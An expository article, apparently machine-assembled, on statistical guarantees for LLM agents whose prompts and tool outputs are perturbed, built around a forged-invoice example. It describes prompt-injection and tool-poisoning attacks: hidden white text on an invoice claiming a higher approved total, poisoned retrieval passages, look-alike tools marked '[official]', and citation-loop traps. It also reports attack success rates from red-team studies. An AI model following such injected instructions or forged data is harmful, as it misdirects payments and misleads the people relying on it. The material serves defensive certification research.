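# Probabilistic guarantees on the final output of an LLM agent when its inputs and tool outputs are perturbed

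## Agents, tool outputs and the form of a guarantee

An LLM agent is a large language model that runs in a loop. It reads a request, calls tools such as a search engine, a database or a payment system, reads what they return, and ends with an answer or an action. A probabilistic guarantee for such an agent is a bound on how often this final output is correct, or at least safe, together with the conditions under which the bound holds. Guarantees are harder to give when someone has altered the agent's inputs. Tools return web pages, emails and files written by strangers, who can insert instructions that the model then follows (indirect prompt injection) or false figures. Records can also be out of date or garbled without an attacker.

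Most published bounds cover one piece of an agent's work, such as a single model call, one choice of tool, or one payment decision. The final answer depends on all the pieces in sequence, so a bound on each piece does not automatically give a useful bound on the answer.

### The agent loop

Suppose an accounts department asks an agent whether an invoice may be paid, and for how much. The agent has three tools, which fetch the purchase order, the invoice and the bank's record of the supplier's account. The order authorises 4,800 euros for office chairs, the invoice is for 4,800 euros, and the bank record matches the account number to the supplier's name. The correct final output is "yes, 4,800 euros". Now suppose a thief has broken into the supplier's mailbox. The invoice has a new account number and a line of white text on a white background, readable by software, which states that the buyer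 has approved a revised total of 48,000 euros.

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, studied nearly the same task, with the payment split into payee, amount and account. They ran five current models in a real agent loop. A realistic injection worked on four of the five, and an agent without special protection then made the fraudulent payment in most attacks.

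At step $t$ of a run, the model receives the history $h_t$, which is the prompt and every tool call and output so far, and samples its next action $a_t$ from a distribution $\pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$. The tool returns $r_t$, which is added to the history, and this repeats until the model writes its final output $Y$. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) represents the whole sequence of prompts, model replies and tool outputs as one string, called the trajectory.

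The awkward part is that $r_t$ depends on $a_t$. The three documents are not a fixed input that a thief could alter once, since the agent decides which of them to open, in what order, and whether to look at the bank record at all. A changed word in the invoice can change the next call, and so the next reply. Even without any alteration, Bjarnason and colleagues found that identical runs part ways early, often within the first few percent of tokens, and that these small differences grow into different strategies. It is therefore cleaner to treat the tools as a rule $e$ that maps each call to a reply, and the agent as a random function

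$$Y = F(x, e, \omega),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $\omega$ stands for all the random draws in the run. A perturbation replaces $x$ by $x'$ and $e$ by $e'$. The altered rule may react to the history, as an attacker would who watches the agent and adapts. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) treats the adversary in this way, as a policy that picks each input from an allowed set after seeing the current state.

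### The general form

Write $B$ for the perturbation budget, the set of altered prompts and tool replies that the guarantee is meant to withstand. It might allow one forged document, or a few changed words; the choice settles much of what the guarantee is worth. Write $J$ for the judge, the rule, program or model that returns 1 when the output has the wanted property (its own errors are a separate problem). The guarantee then reads

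$$\min_{(x',e') \in B} \; \Pr_{\omega}\big[\,J(F(x',e',\omega)) = 1\,\big] \;\geq\; 1-\varepsilon.$$

In words: for every perturbation within the budget, the output property holds with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Nobody can calculate that probability exactly for a large model, so a certifier runs the agent a number of times, collects data $D$, and computes a value of $\varepsilon$ from them. An unlucky sample can give a value that is too optimistic. The second half of the guarantee limits how often this happens:

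$$\Pr_{D}\big[\text{the inequality above is true for the computed } \varepsilon\,\big] \;\geq\; 1-\delta.$$

The quantity $1-\delta$ is the confidence level. A certificate consists of the computed bound, the confidence level and the assumptions behind both.

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, prove a theorem close to this. It states that, with confidence $1-\delta$ over logged data, the probability that an agent reaches an unsafe state within a set number of steps is at most $\varepsilon$. Their guarantee holds for every model that might sit behind a filter, but the invoice question needs one that holds for every document. Because a wired payment cannot be reversed, they treat an unsafe state as permanent, so a run that once paid the wrong account counts as a failure whatever the agent writes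 afterwards. The guarantee in *CAGE*, by Delattre, Wang and Cao (2026), does cover different tool outputs. Their gate, a check outside the model, allows an action only if it is safe for every record within a stated distance of the one the gate has read. When the safety policy is an executable program, this guarantee is deterministic, but it covers one action and not a whole run.

In the formula, "for every" stands outside the probability, so an attacker may pick the worst alteration but cannot foresee the model's random draws. If "for every" stood inside, the guarantee would be stronger and harder to obtain, because with probability $1-\varepsilon$ the draws would have to be such that no alteration succeeds.

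Pandey and colleagues distinguish two output properties that people tend to merge. Under exact-value tolerance, the agent must still reach 4,800 euros, however the thief uses the budget. Under safety with abstention, it must either reach 4,800 euros or pass the case to a person. Safety with abstention needs far less corroborating evidence, which is why it is popular, but an agent that refers every invoice to a person meets it. Baheri and Wei likewise call the version of their filter that always halts "safe and useless", though its certified risk is zero. A bound on safety with abstention therefore means little without the abstention rate.

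### Three sources of chance

Reports on agents often give a figure such as "99%" without a stated denominator. The figure can reflect three different kinds of randomness.

One source of variation is the model's own sampling. If an agent runs repeatedly on a single invoice case with the documents unchanged, its answers will differ. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) bound the probability that one fixed prompt leads to a harmful output. They note that earlier estimates drew prompts from a dataset and so measured the randomness of the choice of prompt. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which in theory makes it always take the most likely next token, does not remove the variation. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 trajectories of three open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks.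 The share of tasks solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between identical runs. Even at temperature zero, the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points in some settings, because inference engines and tool environments also add variation.

Another is the draw of tasks, since next month's invoices will differ from last month's. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, builds its framework on the distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. ExecutiveGov summarises the first as performance on a fixed set of questions and the second as performance across the wider population of similar questions.

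A single average mixes these two kinds of chance, so it can hide large differences between tasks. In the experiments of Bjarnason and colleagues, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on a first attempt and 15.5% of tasks in all five attempts. If every task had had the same 34.4% chance of success, the model would have solved only about 0.5% of them five times in a row. Much of the uncertainty therefore came from differences between tasks, since the model solved some nearly always and others hardly ever. In the accounts department, a 99% success rate over all invoices is likewise compatible with failure every time on the 1% that arrive in a foreign currency.

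The last source of randomness is the certifier's finite sample of test runs, which has no bearing on how the agent behaves in service. $\delta$ accounts for this randomness, while $\varepsilon$ accounts for the model's sampling. $\varepsilon$ also covers the draw of tasks if the claim is about invoices in general, but not if it is about one case.

### The exact binomial bound

The standard way to turn test runs into a bound with a stated $\delta$ is the Clopper-Pearson method, which dates from 1934. Let $p$ be the true success rate and suppose the certifier makes $n$ independent runs. All $n$ succeed with probability $p^n$. If $p$ were below 0.99, then 299 successes in 299 runs would occur with probability below $0.99^{299} \approx 0.0495$. A certifier who announces "at least 99%" after 299 clean runs, and only then, will therefore be wrong less than 5% of the time. With $k$ successes in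 $n$ runs, the lower bound $p_L$ is the solution of

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p_L^{\,i}\,(1-p_L)^{n-i} = \delta,$$

and for a clean record ($k=n$) this reduces to $p_L = \delta^{1/n}$. At 95% confidence, 299 clean runs give 99.0% and 1,000 clean runs give 99.7%. One failure among the 299 lowers the bound to about 98.4%.

| Claim about the success rate | Confidence | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
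| at least 99%, no failures seen | 95% | 299 |
| at least 99%, one failure seen | 95% | 473 |
| at least 99%, no failures seen | 99.9% | 688 |
| at least 99.9%, no failures seen | 95% | 2,995 |

Raising confidence by cutting $\delta$ by a factor of fifty takes little more than twice as many runs, while raising reliability by cutting $\varepsilon$ by a factor of ten takes ten times as many. Even 99% reliability is not a high standard for a department that handles 1,000 invoices a month, since it permits ten wrong decisions.

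The figures assume a one-sided bound, which is what a safety claim needs. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided bound, which splits the error between an upper and a lower limit. With that bound, 299 clean runs give a lower limit of only 98.8%, and reaching 99% takes 368. Such choices can make a target impossible to reach with the planned number of runs. *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026) required a medical text system to reach a bound of 0.99 on 100 perturbed copies of each example, at a stricter confidence level. At that level, even 100 successes out of 100 give a bound of 0.948, so no example could have passed. The test needed 528 copies of each example.

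The Clopper-Pearson method makes no approximation, so it holds at any sample size. The normal approximation fails near 0 and 1, where safety claims are made, and its interval shrinks to zero width when there are no failures. But *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the Clopper-Pearson method to control policies, states that the outcomes of whole episodes must be independent and identically distributed. Steps within one run never meet this condition because each depends on what came before, as Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. The certifier can instead count each complete run as one success or failure and start every run afresh. The assumption is broken if the agent remembers anything from an earlier run, such as the last invoice. It is also broken if the certifier sees a failure at run 150, adjusts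 the prompt and starts again until 299 runs pass without a failure.

The system must also stay the same between certification and deployment. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) lists the weights, the decoding procedure, the system prompt and the distribution of prompts as things that must not change. An agent that calls a hosted model can lose its certificate when the provider updates the model, and Bensalem and colleagues accept that they would then need new runs to estimate their probabilities again.

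### Clean runs and altered inputs

All 299 runs used honest documents, so they provide no evidence about the thief's attack. The bound applies to a single point of the budget $B$, while the guarantee concerns the lowest success rate anywhere in it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) rightly scores consistency over repeated runs separately from robustness to faults. Its consistency score for a task is $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of runs that succeed, so an agent that pays the forged invoice every time has $\hat p = 0$ and a perfect consistency score of 1.

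The natural fix is to alter the documents at random and count the successes again. This yields a distributional guarantee, a bound on the average outcome when perturbations come from a stated distribution. *Lumos* (2025), a framework for certifying language-model systems, gives the standard procedure, which is to draw $N$ independent prompts from the distribution, count the successes, and compute the confidence interval. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, extend it to an agent that picks tools over ten rounds while outsiders keep adding misleading ones. Each trial draws a new request and a new sequence of added tools, and a wrong pick in any round fails the trial. After 1,000 trials per setting, the upper bound on the success rate was about 20% under the two strongest kinds of interference, far below the rate on clean tool lists.

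A high average success rate over random alterations does not guarantee a high success rate under the worst one. Suppose one wording in a million makes the agent pay the wrong account. A test of 299 random wordings will miss it 99.97% of the time, and a thief needs only that one. If the budget allowed only 1,000 alterations, the certifier could test each separately with $\delta$ split a thousand ways, but this would take 986 clean runs per alteration, or nearly a million in total. Free text allows vastly more alterations. Sampling can refute a worst-case guarantee much more easily than it can establish one, because the worst-case success rate can be no higher than the average. The 20% upper bound that Yeon and colleagues report therefore also applies to the success rate under the worst interference in their distribution.

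Neither a benchmark score nor an attack success rate is a certificate. A benchmark score usually comes from one run per task on a fixed list of questions, with no perturbation budget and often no confidence level. Such a score may not even show which of two agents is better. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which reviews such experiments, cites an estimate that it takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark to detect a two-point gain and about 36 to detect a one-point gain.

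An attack success rate, the share of attacks that made a system misbehave, does at least involve perturbations. But Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that it only estimates a quantity defined by the threat model, the judge and the way attempts are counted. For example, when the US AI Safety Institute repeated its attacks on agents, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases, a company that makes machine-learning tools. The rate also depends on the attackers. Dziemian (2026), writing for the security company Gray Swan, reports a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 frontier models and broke each one at least once. If one model had survived, that would have been evidence only about those people's methods, since later attackers don't draw from the same pool of attacks.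 Sampling error aside, a 2% attack success rate shows that the worst-case failure rate is at least 2%, but a certificate has to give an upper bound.

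## What counts as a bounded perturbation

Published certificates for language models and their tools use five main kinds of perturbation budget. Some come from work on text classifiers, which read one text and return one label, and they vary in how well they fit an agent that pays invoices.

### Five kinds of budget

The simplest budget counts edits. *AdaptDel* (2025), a method for certifying text classifiers, defines the edit distance between two texts as the smallest number of deletions, insertions and substitutions that turns one into the other. A budget of $r$ allows every text within distance $r$ of the original. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) allows only substitutions and lets an attacker replace up to $d$ percent of the words with any others, whereas some earlier certificates restricted the attacker to a list of synonyms. The size of a change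 depends on whether the budget counts characters or words. On the invoice, turning "4,800" into "9,800" changes one character. Replacing the account number may take twenty character edits, but only one word substitution if the supplier prints it without spaces.

Other certificates cover only attacks that add text and leave the existing text unchanged. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) guarantees that a safety filter still recognises a harmful prompt after an attacker adds an adversarial sequence up to a set length. The guarantee does not hold if the attacker also rewords the harmful prompt. This kind of bound would cover the thief's hidden line about a revised total, if the line is short enough, but not the overwritten account number. A thief limited to additions could still undermine the correct account number by adding a sentence that says the bank details above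 are out of date.

For an agent that reads several documents, the natural bound is on the number of documents an attacker can change. *PRA-RAG* (2026) is a defence for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up passages and adds them to the model's prompt. Its default test retrieves eight passages and poisons one of them (20%, rounded down). The attacker may write anything in that passage. With three documents and a budget of one, the thief may rewrite the whole invoice but cannot change the purchase order or the bank record.

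Counting documents is misleading when one attacker controls several of them. Pandey and colleagues therefore count control domains, the separate parties an attacker would have to compromise. They examined 450 packages from npm, a public registry of JavaScript code, looking for independent evidence of which code repository each package came from. About 16% of the packages seemed to have three independent sources of evidence. Two of the three were always GitHub products, so a single compromise could forge the evidence from both, and no package had more than two independent sources. Similarly, if the supplier's mailbox delivers both the invoice and a letter confirming the account number, a thief who compromises the mailbox can forge both.

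Some tools return records with fixed fields instead of free text. Delattre and colleagues write such a record as $(s,x)$, where $s$ holds the labels and $x$ the numbers. With $\eta$ for the numerical limit, their budget contains

$$\{(s',x') : s' \text{ differs from } s \text{ in at most } d \text{ labels},\ \|x'-x\|_2 \le \eta\}.$$

The limits on wrong labels and numerical drift come from measured faults in software that assembles records. The perturbation set must allow both kinds of error at once, because separate certificates for each do not cover the combination. Suppose the agent may pay up to 5,000 euros on an approved order but only 4,850 on a provisional one, and the order is for 4,800 with a possible drift of 100. With drift alone, the agent pays at most 4,900 on an approved order, which is allowed. With a wrong label alone, it pays 4,800 on a provisional order, which is also allowed.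 With both errors, it can pay 4,900 on a provisional order, which breaks the rule.

Finally, an attacker may add tools to the list from which the agent chooses. Yeon and colleagues point out that tool descriptions are discrete text with no natural perturbation radius, so they draw the inserted tools from a stated distribution. A language model writes the tools, and a program adds look-alike characters, copied parameter lists and markers such as "v2" or "[official]". Limiting the attacker to one inserted tool does not limit what that tool can return. If the agent picks the attacker's "bank_record_v2", the attacker writes all of its output.

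### One tool output or the whole run

A perturbation budget for an agent must also specify how the limit applies over time. Let $\Delta_t$ be the size of the alteration to the $t$-th tool output, measured against the unaltered reply to the same call. A per-output budget requires $\Delta_t \le b$ at every step, while a whole-run budget requires $\sum_t \Delta_t \le c$. In a run of 30 calls, a per-output limit of two edited tokens permits 60 edits in total, while a whole-run limit of two permits only two, which the attacker may place anywhere. A certificate for a per-output limit of $b$ therefore also covers a whole-run limit of $b$, but covering a per-output limit of $b$ over $T$ calls requires a certificate for a whole-run limit of at least $Tb$.

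This distinction first arose in research on reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) certifies the expected total reward in games such as Pong under one budget for the entire episode. An attacker can save that budget for the few moments that decide the game, as the attack built to test the method did. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts such certificates with an earlier method that certified each step separately, against an adversary who does not adapt. The adaptive adversary is the realistic one for the invoice, because the thief profits from altering the account number, not the order for office chairs.

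The number of tool calls an agent makes is not fixed in advance. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, changed the answer-relevant content of tool replies for 14 models and found that agents often made more calls when the replies were false. If the limit on perturbation applies to each output separately, an attack can therefore increase the total perturbation allowed by causing more calls.

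It also matters whether an alteration persists. *When Tools Lie* (2026), a study of agents solving mathematical problems, corrupted one tool result and left later results intact. In one group of 55 corrupted trials, 39 agents then made a different call, 5 made no further call, and 11 repeated the identical call and received the true value, so some of the recoveries may be luck. By contrast, a thief who changes the bank's record changes it for every later reading. Counting corrupted sources covers this case without extra rules, because each source counts once however often the agent consults it.

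### Three hard cases

Changing one digit of the amount on an invoice is about the smallest edit possible, but it can cost the department thousands of euros. Edit budgets allow it and treat it like a misspelt street name. *RAGStress* (2026), a benchmark of degraded retrieval, groups numeric typos with irrelevant passages and puts factual corruption in another class, although a wrong digit on an invoice is a factual corruption. Agents often pass such errors on. In one test, Yang and colleagues multiplied or divided the numbers returned by a code executor by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and sometimes reversed the sign. On average, the agents put the false number into their final answer 35.5% of the time. When the sign stayed the same, they did so about half the time, even on problems they could solve without the tool.

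A supplier could paraphrase a 200-word invoice so that nearly every word changes but every fact stays the same. An edit budget that covers this paraphrase has to allow about 200 substitutions, so it also covers every other 200-word text, including fraudulent invoices. A worst-case guarantee over that budget can hold only for an agent whose answer does not depend on the invoice. A budget defined by meaning ("every text that states the same facts") would include the paraphrase and exclude the fraudulent invoices, but someone has to decide which texts qualify, and it provides no distance to calculate with. In practice, certifiers sample paraphrases, which gives a distributional guarantee.

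The last case is a tool output that is replaced entirely. This can happen without an attacker. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists failed calls and truncated, misleading or redundant replies as ordinary tool faults, and a failed call returns an error message in place of the whole record. Replacements that keep the expected format are harder to notice. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) builds its tests from these, including stale summaries, unit-conversion errors and wrong labels. Delattre and colleagues exclude fabricated records and compromised tools from their certificate.

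| Budget | One digit of the amount changes | Invoice reworded, same facts | Invoice replaced by a forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most $r$ edited tokens | covered | only if $r$ is near the full length | only if $r$ is near the full length |
| Added text up to a set length | not covered | not covered | not covered |
| At most $k$ corrupted sources, $k \ge 1$ | covered | covered | covered |
| Typed record, limited label errors and drift | only if the change is within the drift | no effect, as only the fields count | not covered |
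| A limited number of inserted tools | not covered | not covered | not covered |

A limit on the number of corrupted sources covers all three cases because it doesn't restrict what happens inside a source. A guarantee that uses this limit therefore needs other, honest sources, which may not exist. Pandey and colleagues counted the authorities behind 70,966 entries in a database of sanctioned people and companies. Roughly three-quarters of the entries had one authority, and only about 15% had three or more.

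### The same answer or the right answer

Most certificates with an edit budget promise invariance, meaning that the output does not change. *AdaptDel* certifies that a classifier's prediction stays the same for every text within the radius. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) defines its radius as the largest number of token edits to a prompt for which the verdict is guaranteed to stay stable. Correctness is a different property. If $w$ is the state of the world and $y^*(w)$ the right answer in it, the two conditions are

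$$\text{invariance: } F(x',e') = F(x,e), \qquad \text{correctness: } F(x',e') = y^*(w).$$

Suppose the supplier really grants a discount and sends an invoice for 4,300 euros, which differs from the old one by a single digit. A model certified as invariant to one edit gives the same amount for both invoices, so it is wrong about at least one of them. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this problem with image classifiers. Human labellers judged that small changes had altered what an image showed, but models with a robustness certificate provably kept their old answer. Defences against the usual kind of attack also lowered accuracy on these images.

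Invariance implies correctness when the model is right on the unaltered input and the right answer is the same for every input in the perturbation budget. The text alone can't establish the second condition. When an amount has been changed from 4,800 to 4,300, the right answer is still 4,800 if a thief made the change but 4,300 if the supplier did, and the two files may be byte-for-byte identical. Checking correctness also requires a reference answer, which can be wrong. An audit in *When Tools Silently Lie* recomputed 60 numerical tasks and found seven reference values outside the permitted tolerance.

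### Two worlds, one observation

If two worlds give an agent identical files but require different answers, no agent can reliably be right in both. In a simplified invoice task, the agent must decide which account to pay, and the bank record is its only source. In world 1, the supplier's account is X and the record shows X. In world 2, the supplier's account is Y, but a thief has altered the record to show X, which is within the budget of one altered record.

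The agent receives the same prompt and the same reply in both worlds, so its output follows the same distribution in both. Let $p$ be the probability that it ends with "pay X" and $q$ the probability that it ends with "pay Y". It is right with probability $p$ in world 1 and $q$ in world 2, and since a run has only one final output,

$$p + q \le 1, \qquad \text{hence} \qquad \min(p,q) \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

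An agent that always believes the record is always right in world 1 and never right in world 2. An agent that picks between the accounts by coin toss is right with probability one half in each world, which is the best possible worst case but too weak to be useful to the department. If the supplier's account could be any of $m$ numbers, the same addition lowers the bound to $1/m$. The argument assumes nothing about how the agent works, so the bound also applies to more capable models. It does not apply to distributional guarantees: if thieves alter one record in 10,000, the agent that always believes the record is right 99.99% of the time on average.

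Suppose the department settles for safety with abstention and wants a wrong payment to have probability at most $\varepsilon$ in each world. "Pay X" is wrong in world 2, so $p \le \varepsilon$. "Pay Y" is wrong in world 1, so $q \le \varepsilon$. Paying any third account is wrong in both worlds, so its probability counts toward both limits. The agent must therefore refer the case with probability at least $1-2\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 1\%$, that is at least 98% of runs, even in world 1, where nobody has tampered with anything.

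Whether two worlds can produce the same altered record depends on how many edits the thief can make. International bank account numbers carry check digits, chosen so that the whole number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97, and changing any single digit changes that remainder. If the thief can change only one digit of the account number, the agent can therefore notice the change and refuse to pay, but it cannot always recover the original number. Raising one digit by 1 and lowering the digit two places to its right by 3 changes the value by a multiple of 97, so two valid numbers can differ in only two digits. A number with just one of those changes is invalid and could have come from either. In general, to notice an alteration of up to $b$ edits, the honest records of any two worlds with different answers must be more than $b$ edits apart, and to recover the right answer they must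 be more than $2b$ apart. Invoice amounts have no check digits, and 4,800 and 9,800 are one edit apart, so without a second source the agent cannot guarantee that it will notice a one-character change or recover the right amount.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, make the argument for requests as well as facts. For example, an email may ask for a travel refund and add that the head of department has approved it. They divide what the agent observes into verified and unverified information. If the approval is genuine in one world and invented in another, and the verified information is the same in both, any policy acts with the same probability in both. Raising that probability lets more attacks through, and lowering it blocks more legitimate requests. The title is stronger than the theorem, which, as they acknowledge, does not establish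 that such a pair of worlds always exists, because this depends on what the agent can verify. An agent can tell the worlds apart by receiving a signed message, asking the user or checking an independent record. They predict that the ambiguity will become more common as agents gain autonomy.

Pandey and colleagues conclude that, for payments, if only one source reports a field and that source can be corrupted, no certifier can safely act on the field without a trusted record outside the budget. This is a special case of their theorem on when execution is safe. In the example, a list of supplier accounts that the department keeps itself would be enough, as long as the thief cannot reach it.

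The agent also cannot avoid the problem by ignoring its tools. Delattre and colleagues use their own two-world argument to show that if an action is safe under one tool reply and unsafe under another, a rule that never reads the reply must be wrong in one of the cases. In their simulated tests, this condition held for 42.5% to 45.6% of matched pairs, depending on the domain. A learned rule that decided before seeing the reply erred 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 0.4% to 0.7% for one that decided afterwards.

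### What perturbations do to agents

These limits concern the worst case. Several studies from 2026 measured how agents fare under particular perturbations, most of them far from optimal attacks.

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) altered one of four things an agent reads: the user's request, the written procedure, the context carried over from earlier conversation, or the tool contract, which describes each tool and its arguments. Each edit removed needed information, added irrelevant material or introduced an error, giving twelve combinations of location and edit type. One language model wrote the edits, and a second rejected any that made the task unsolvable or changed the correct answer, so invariance and correctness largely coincide in this benchmark. Ten models each attempted 25 tasks from APEX-Agents (banking, consulting and legal work) and 25 from Toolathlon (long tasks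 across software applications), once unaltered and once under each of the twelve combinations.

Every model scored lower on both benchmarks. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a relative loss of 21.8%, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, a relative loss of 26.4%. Each episode ran only once, so a single model's loss includes the ordinary variation between identical runs, but chance alone is very unlikely to have lowered the score in all twenty comparisons. Losses varied widely between models. On APEX-Agents, Kimi-K3 lost 2.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 46.6%.

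Xu and colleagues read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had solved the original task but failed the altered one. In 27 of them, the model never mentioned that anything might be wrong. In one task, it had to calculate the value an acquisition would add, by multiplying the target's earnings by the difference between two multiples. The perturbation deleted one multiple from the notes, but it still appeared twice in the slides available to the agent. The agent multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported 2,097.0, when the right answer was 5,871.6 million dollars.

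*AgentPerturb* does not perturb the tools' actual replies, which may be the weakest point. Across the 15,456 perturbed instances in *ToolRobustBench* (2026), robustness fell especially sharply when the perturbation hit tool outputs. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, attacked agents with software that changes tools' replies before they reach the agent. They made more than 11,000 runs on five agents, built on 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and later repeated part of the work on newer models.

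In one set of experiments, Zhan and colleagues had agents judge factual claims from ten retrieved passages, some of them poisoned. They measured drift, the share of wrong verdicts among runs that reached a verdict. Drift was 7.9% with clean passages, 40.2% with one poisoned passage, 55.8% with three and 57.9% with five. Five newer-generation models still averaged 42.5% with five poisoned passages, ranging from 26.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 52.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

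Another set placed fake papers in a citation database, linked so that an agent following references would loop. The original agents entered these traps in 59.1% of runs and the newer ones in 72.7%. Llama-3-70B appeared nearly immune at 5.6%, but only 8 of its 450 runs followed any references, and 7 of those 8 entered a trap.

The five budgets cover these perturbations very unevenly:

- **Tool contracts.** Writing "search-code" for "search_code" is a one-character edit, and adding a fake tool fits a budget of inserted tools. Removing a tool fits none of the five. For the model Hunyuan-3-High, the worst change was a false tool description, which cost 21.1 percentage points of success, against 4.3 for a fake tool and 5.3 for a missing one. These figures rest on about 20 cases each. A false description is a matter of a few dozen tokens, and an edit budget has to be at least that large to include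 it.
- **Requests and procedures.** A deleted fact lies within a modest edit budget if deletions count, but outside a budget of substitutions. One permitted way of making a request redundant was to put at least 300 words of backstory in front of it, and an addition budget has to be at least that long to cover such a request. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, the method takes longer and misjudges more harmless prompts as the permitted length grows.
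- **Poisoned passages.** A budget of corrupted passages fits exactly. With five of ten forged, the two-world argument applies: five honest passages may support a claim that five forged ones deny, and the same ten passages could arise with the roles reversed. The agent's own knowledge may still decide the matter, but the passages cannot. With three forged, the honest passages hold a majority, and if each of them states the answer a simple vote would find it. The agents were nonetheless wrong in more than half of their verdicts.
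- **Citation traps.** The fake entries are complete fabrications, so small edit budgets do not reach them. A count of corrupted sources does, but the whole database is one source, and once it is corrupted the agent has no honest one left.

Perturbations can also occur together, and *ToolRobustBench* reports that robustness to a mixture cannot be inferred from its weaker component alone. Yang and colleagues gave six models tasks that required retrieving a fact and then doing a calculation. Accuracy was above 98% when both tools returned true information and between 19.8% and 26.2% when both returned false information. The forged invoice also combines two changes, an overwritten account number and an added line about a revised total. An addition budget does not cover the account number, an edit budget must be large enough for both changes together, and a count of corrupted sources treats both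 changes as one corruption.

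## Bounds obtained by sampling perturbations

For a distributional guarantee, the certifier fixes a distribution $\Delta$ over altered prompts and tool outputs and bounds the average success rate under it:

$$p_\Delta = \Pr_{(x',e')\sim\Delta,\;\omega}\big[\,J(F(x',e',\omega)) = 1\,\big].$$

Each trial draws a new perturbation from $\Delta$, so the trials are independent and the Clopper-Pearson bound holds as it does for unperturbed runs. The hard part is choosing and specifying $\Delta$. In *Lumos*, a specification is a program that first sets the confidence level, the number of samples and the estimation method, and then generates the samples.

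The scope of the result depends on whether $\Delta$ draws new tasks as well as new alterations. *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* kept the task fixed and made 100 variants of each medical text, with one or two small edits such as a changed abbreviation, a synonym or a character that a scanner might misread. Runs on the variants of one text support a claim about that text only, and the study rightly does not count the variants as independent patients.

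### Ten rounds of tool selection

LLMCert-T, the tool-selection procedure of Yeon and colleagues, draws a new task as well as new alterations in every trial. A trial runs as follows:

1. The certifier draws a user request, such as "Book a meeting room for tomorrow at 3 pm".
2. A language model, the generator, writes five misleading tools and adds them to a pool of 300.
3. A retriever, which scores how well each tool's description matches the request, puts the ten best on a shortlist.
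4. The model under test, the selector, reads the name, description, parameters and permission level of each tool on the shortlist and picks one. It cannot see the code.
5. A judge decides whether the chosen tool satisfies the request. If it does not, the trial ends as a failure.
6. If it does, the generator learns which tool the selector chose and writes five new ones to replace the old five, with the instruction to be more persuasive than that choice. The trial returns to step 3.

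A trial succeeds if the selector makes ten suitable picks in a row. The rounds depend on one another, but the certifier counts only whole trials. With Llama-3.1 8B as the selector and Gemma-3 4B as the generator, the success rate in five batches of 200 trials ranged from 13% to 21% when the inserted tools were plausible but useless. That is about 180 successes in 1,000 trials, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.20 on the success probability.

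Yeon and colleagues ran this procedure for five kinds of interference. The bound was also about 0.20 when the generator wrote near-copies of suitable tools to push them off the shortlist. It was 0.65 for tools that required administrator rights, 0.73 for alarming descriptions that made the selector refuse, and 0.75 for tools that served a related purpose. The selectors erred more by trusting signs of credibility than by misreading the request. When asked to book the meeting room, one chose "TimeBridge Pro [official]", which was described as a verified, enterprise-grade solution but did not book rooms.

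A registry might try to solve this by making sure that a suitable tool always reaches the selector. By the tenth round, the near-copies had pushed every suitable tool off the shortlist in 89% of trials, so Yeon and colleagues replaced the lowest-scoring entry with the benchmark's correct tool whenever the shortlist contained no suitable one. This raised the upper bound for plausible but useless tools from 0.20 to 0.43, so even with a suitable tool always on the shortlist, the selector went wrong at some point in at least 57% of trials.

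The four selectors picked a suitable tool 71% to 77% of the time on the unaltered pool, which Yeon and colleagues compare with the bound of 0.20 after ten rounds. The comparison is not quite fair, because the first figure is for a single pick and the second is for ten in a row. But the bound was 0.50 after one round, so a large loss remains when the number of picks is equal. The selectors are also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, so these figures should not be applied to frontier models.

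The number depends heavily on the sampled attacker. These are the upper bounds for Llama-3.1 8B against plausible but useless tools:

| Sampled attacker | Upper bound on success |
|---|---|
| Five inserted tools, ten rounds, feedback from each pick | 0.20 |
| The same, but one round | 0.50 |
| The same, but one inserted tool | 0.39 |
| The same, but ten inserted tools | 0.09 |
| The same, but no feedback | 0.37 |

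### What the upper bound proves

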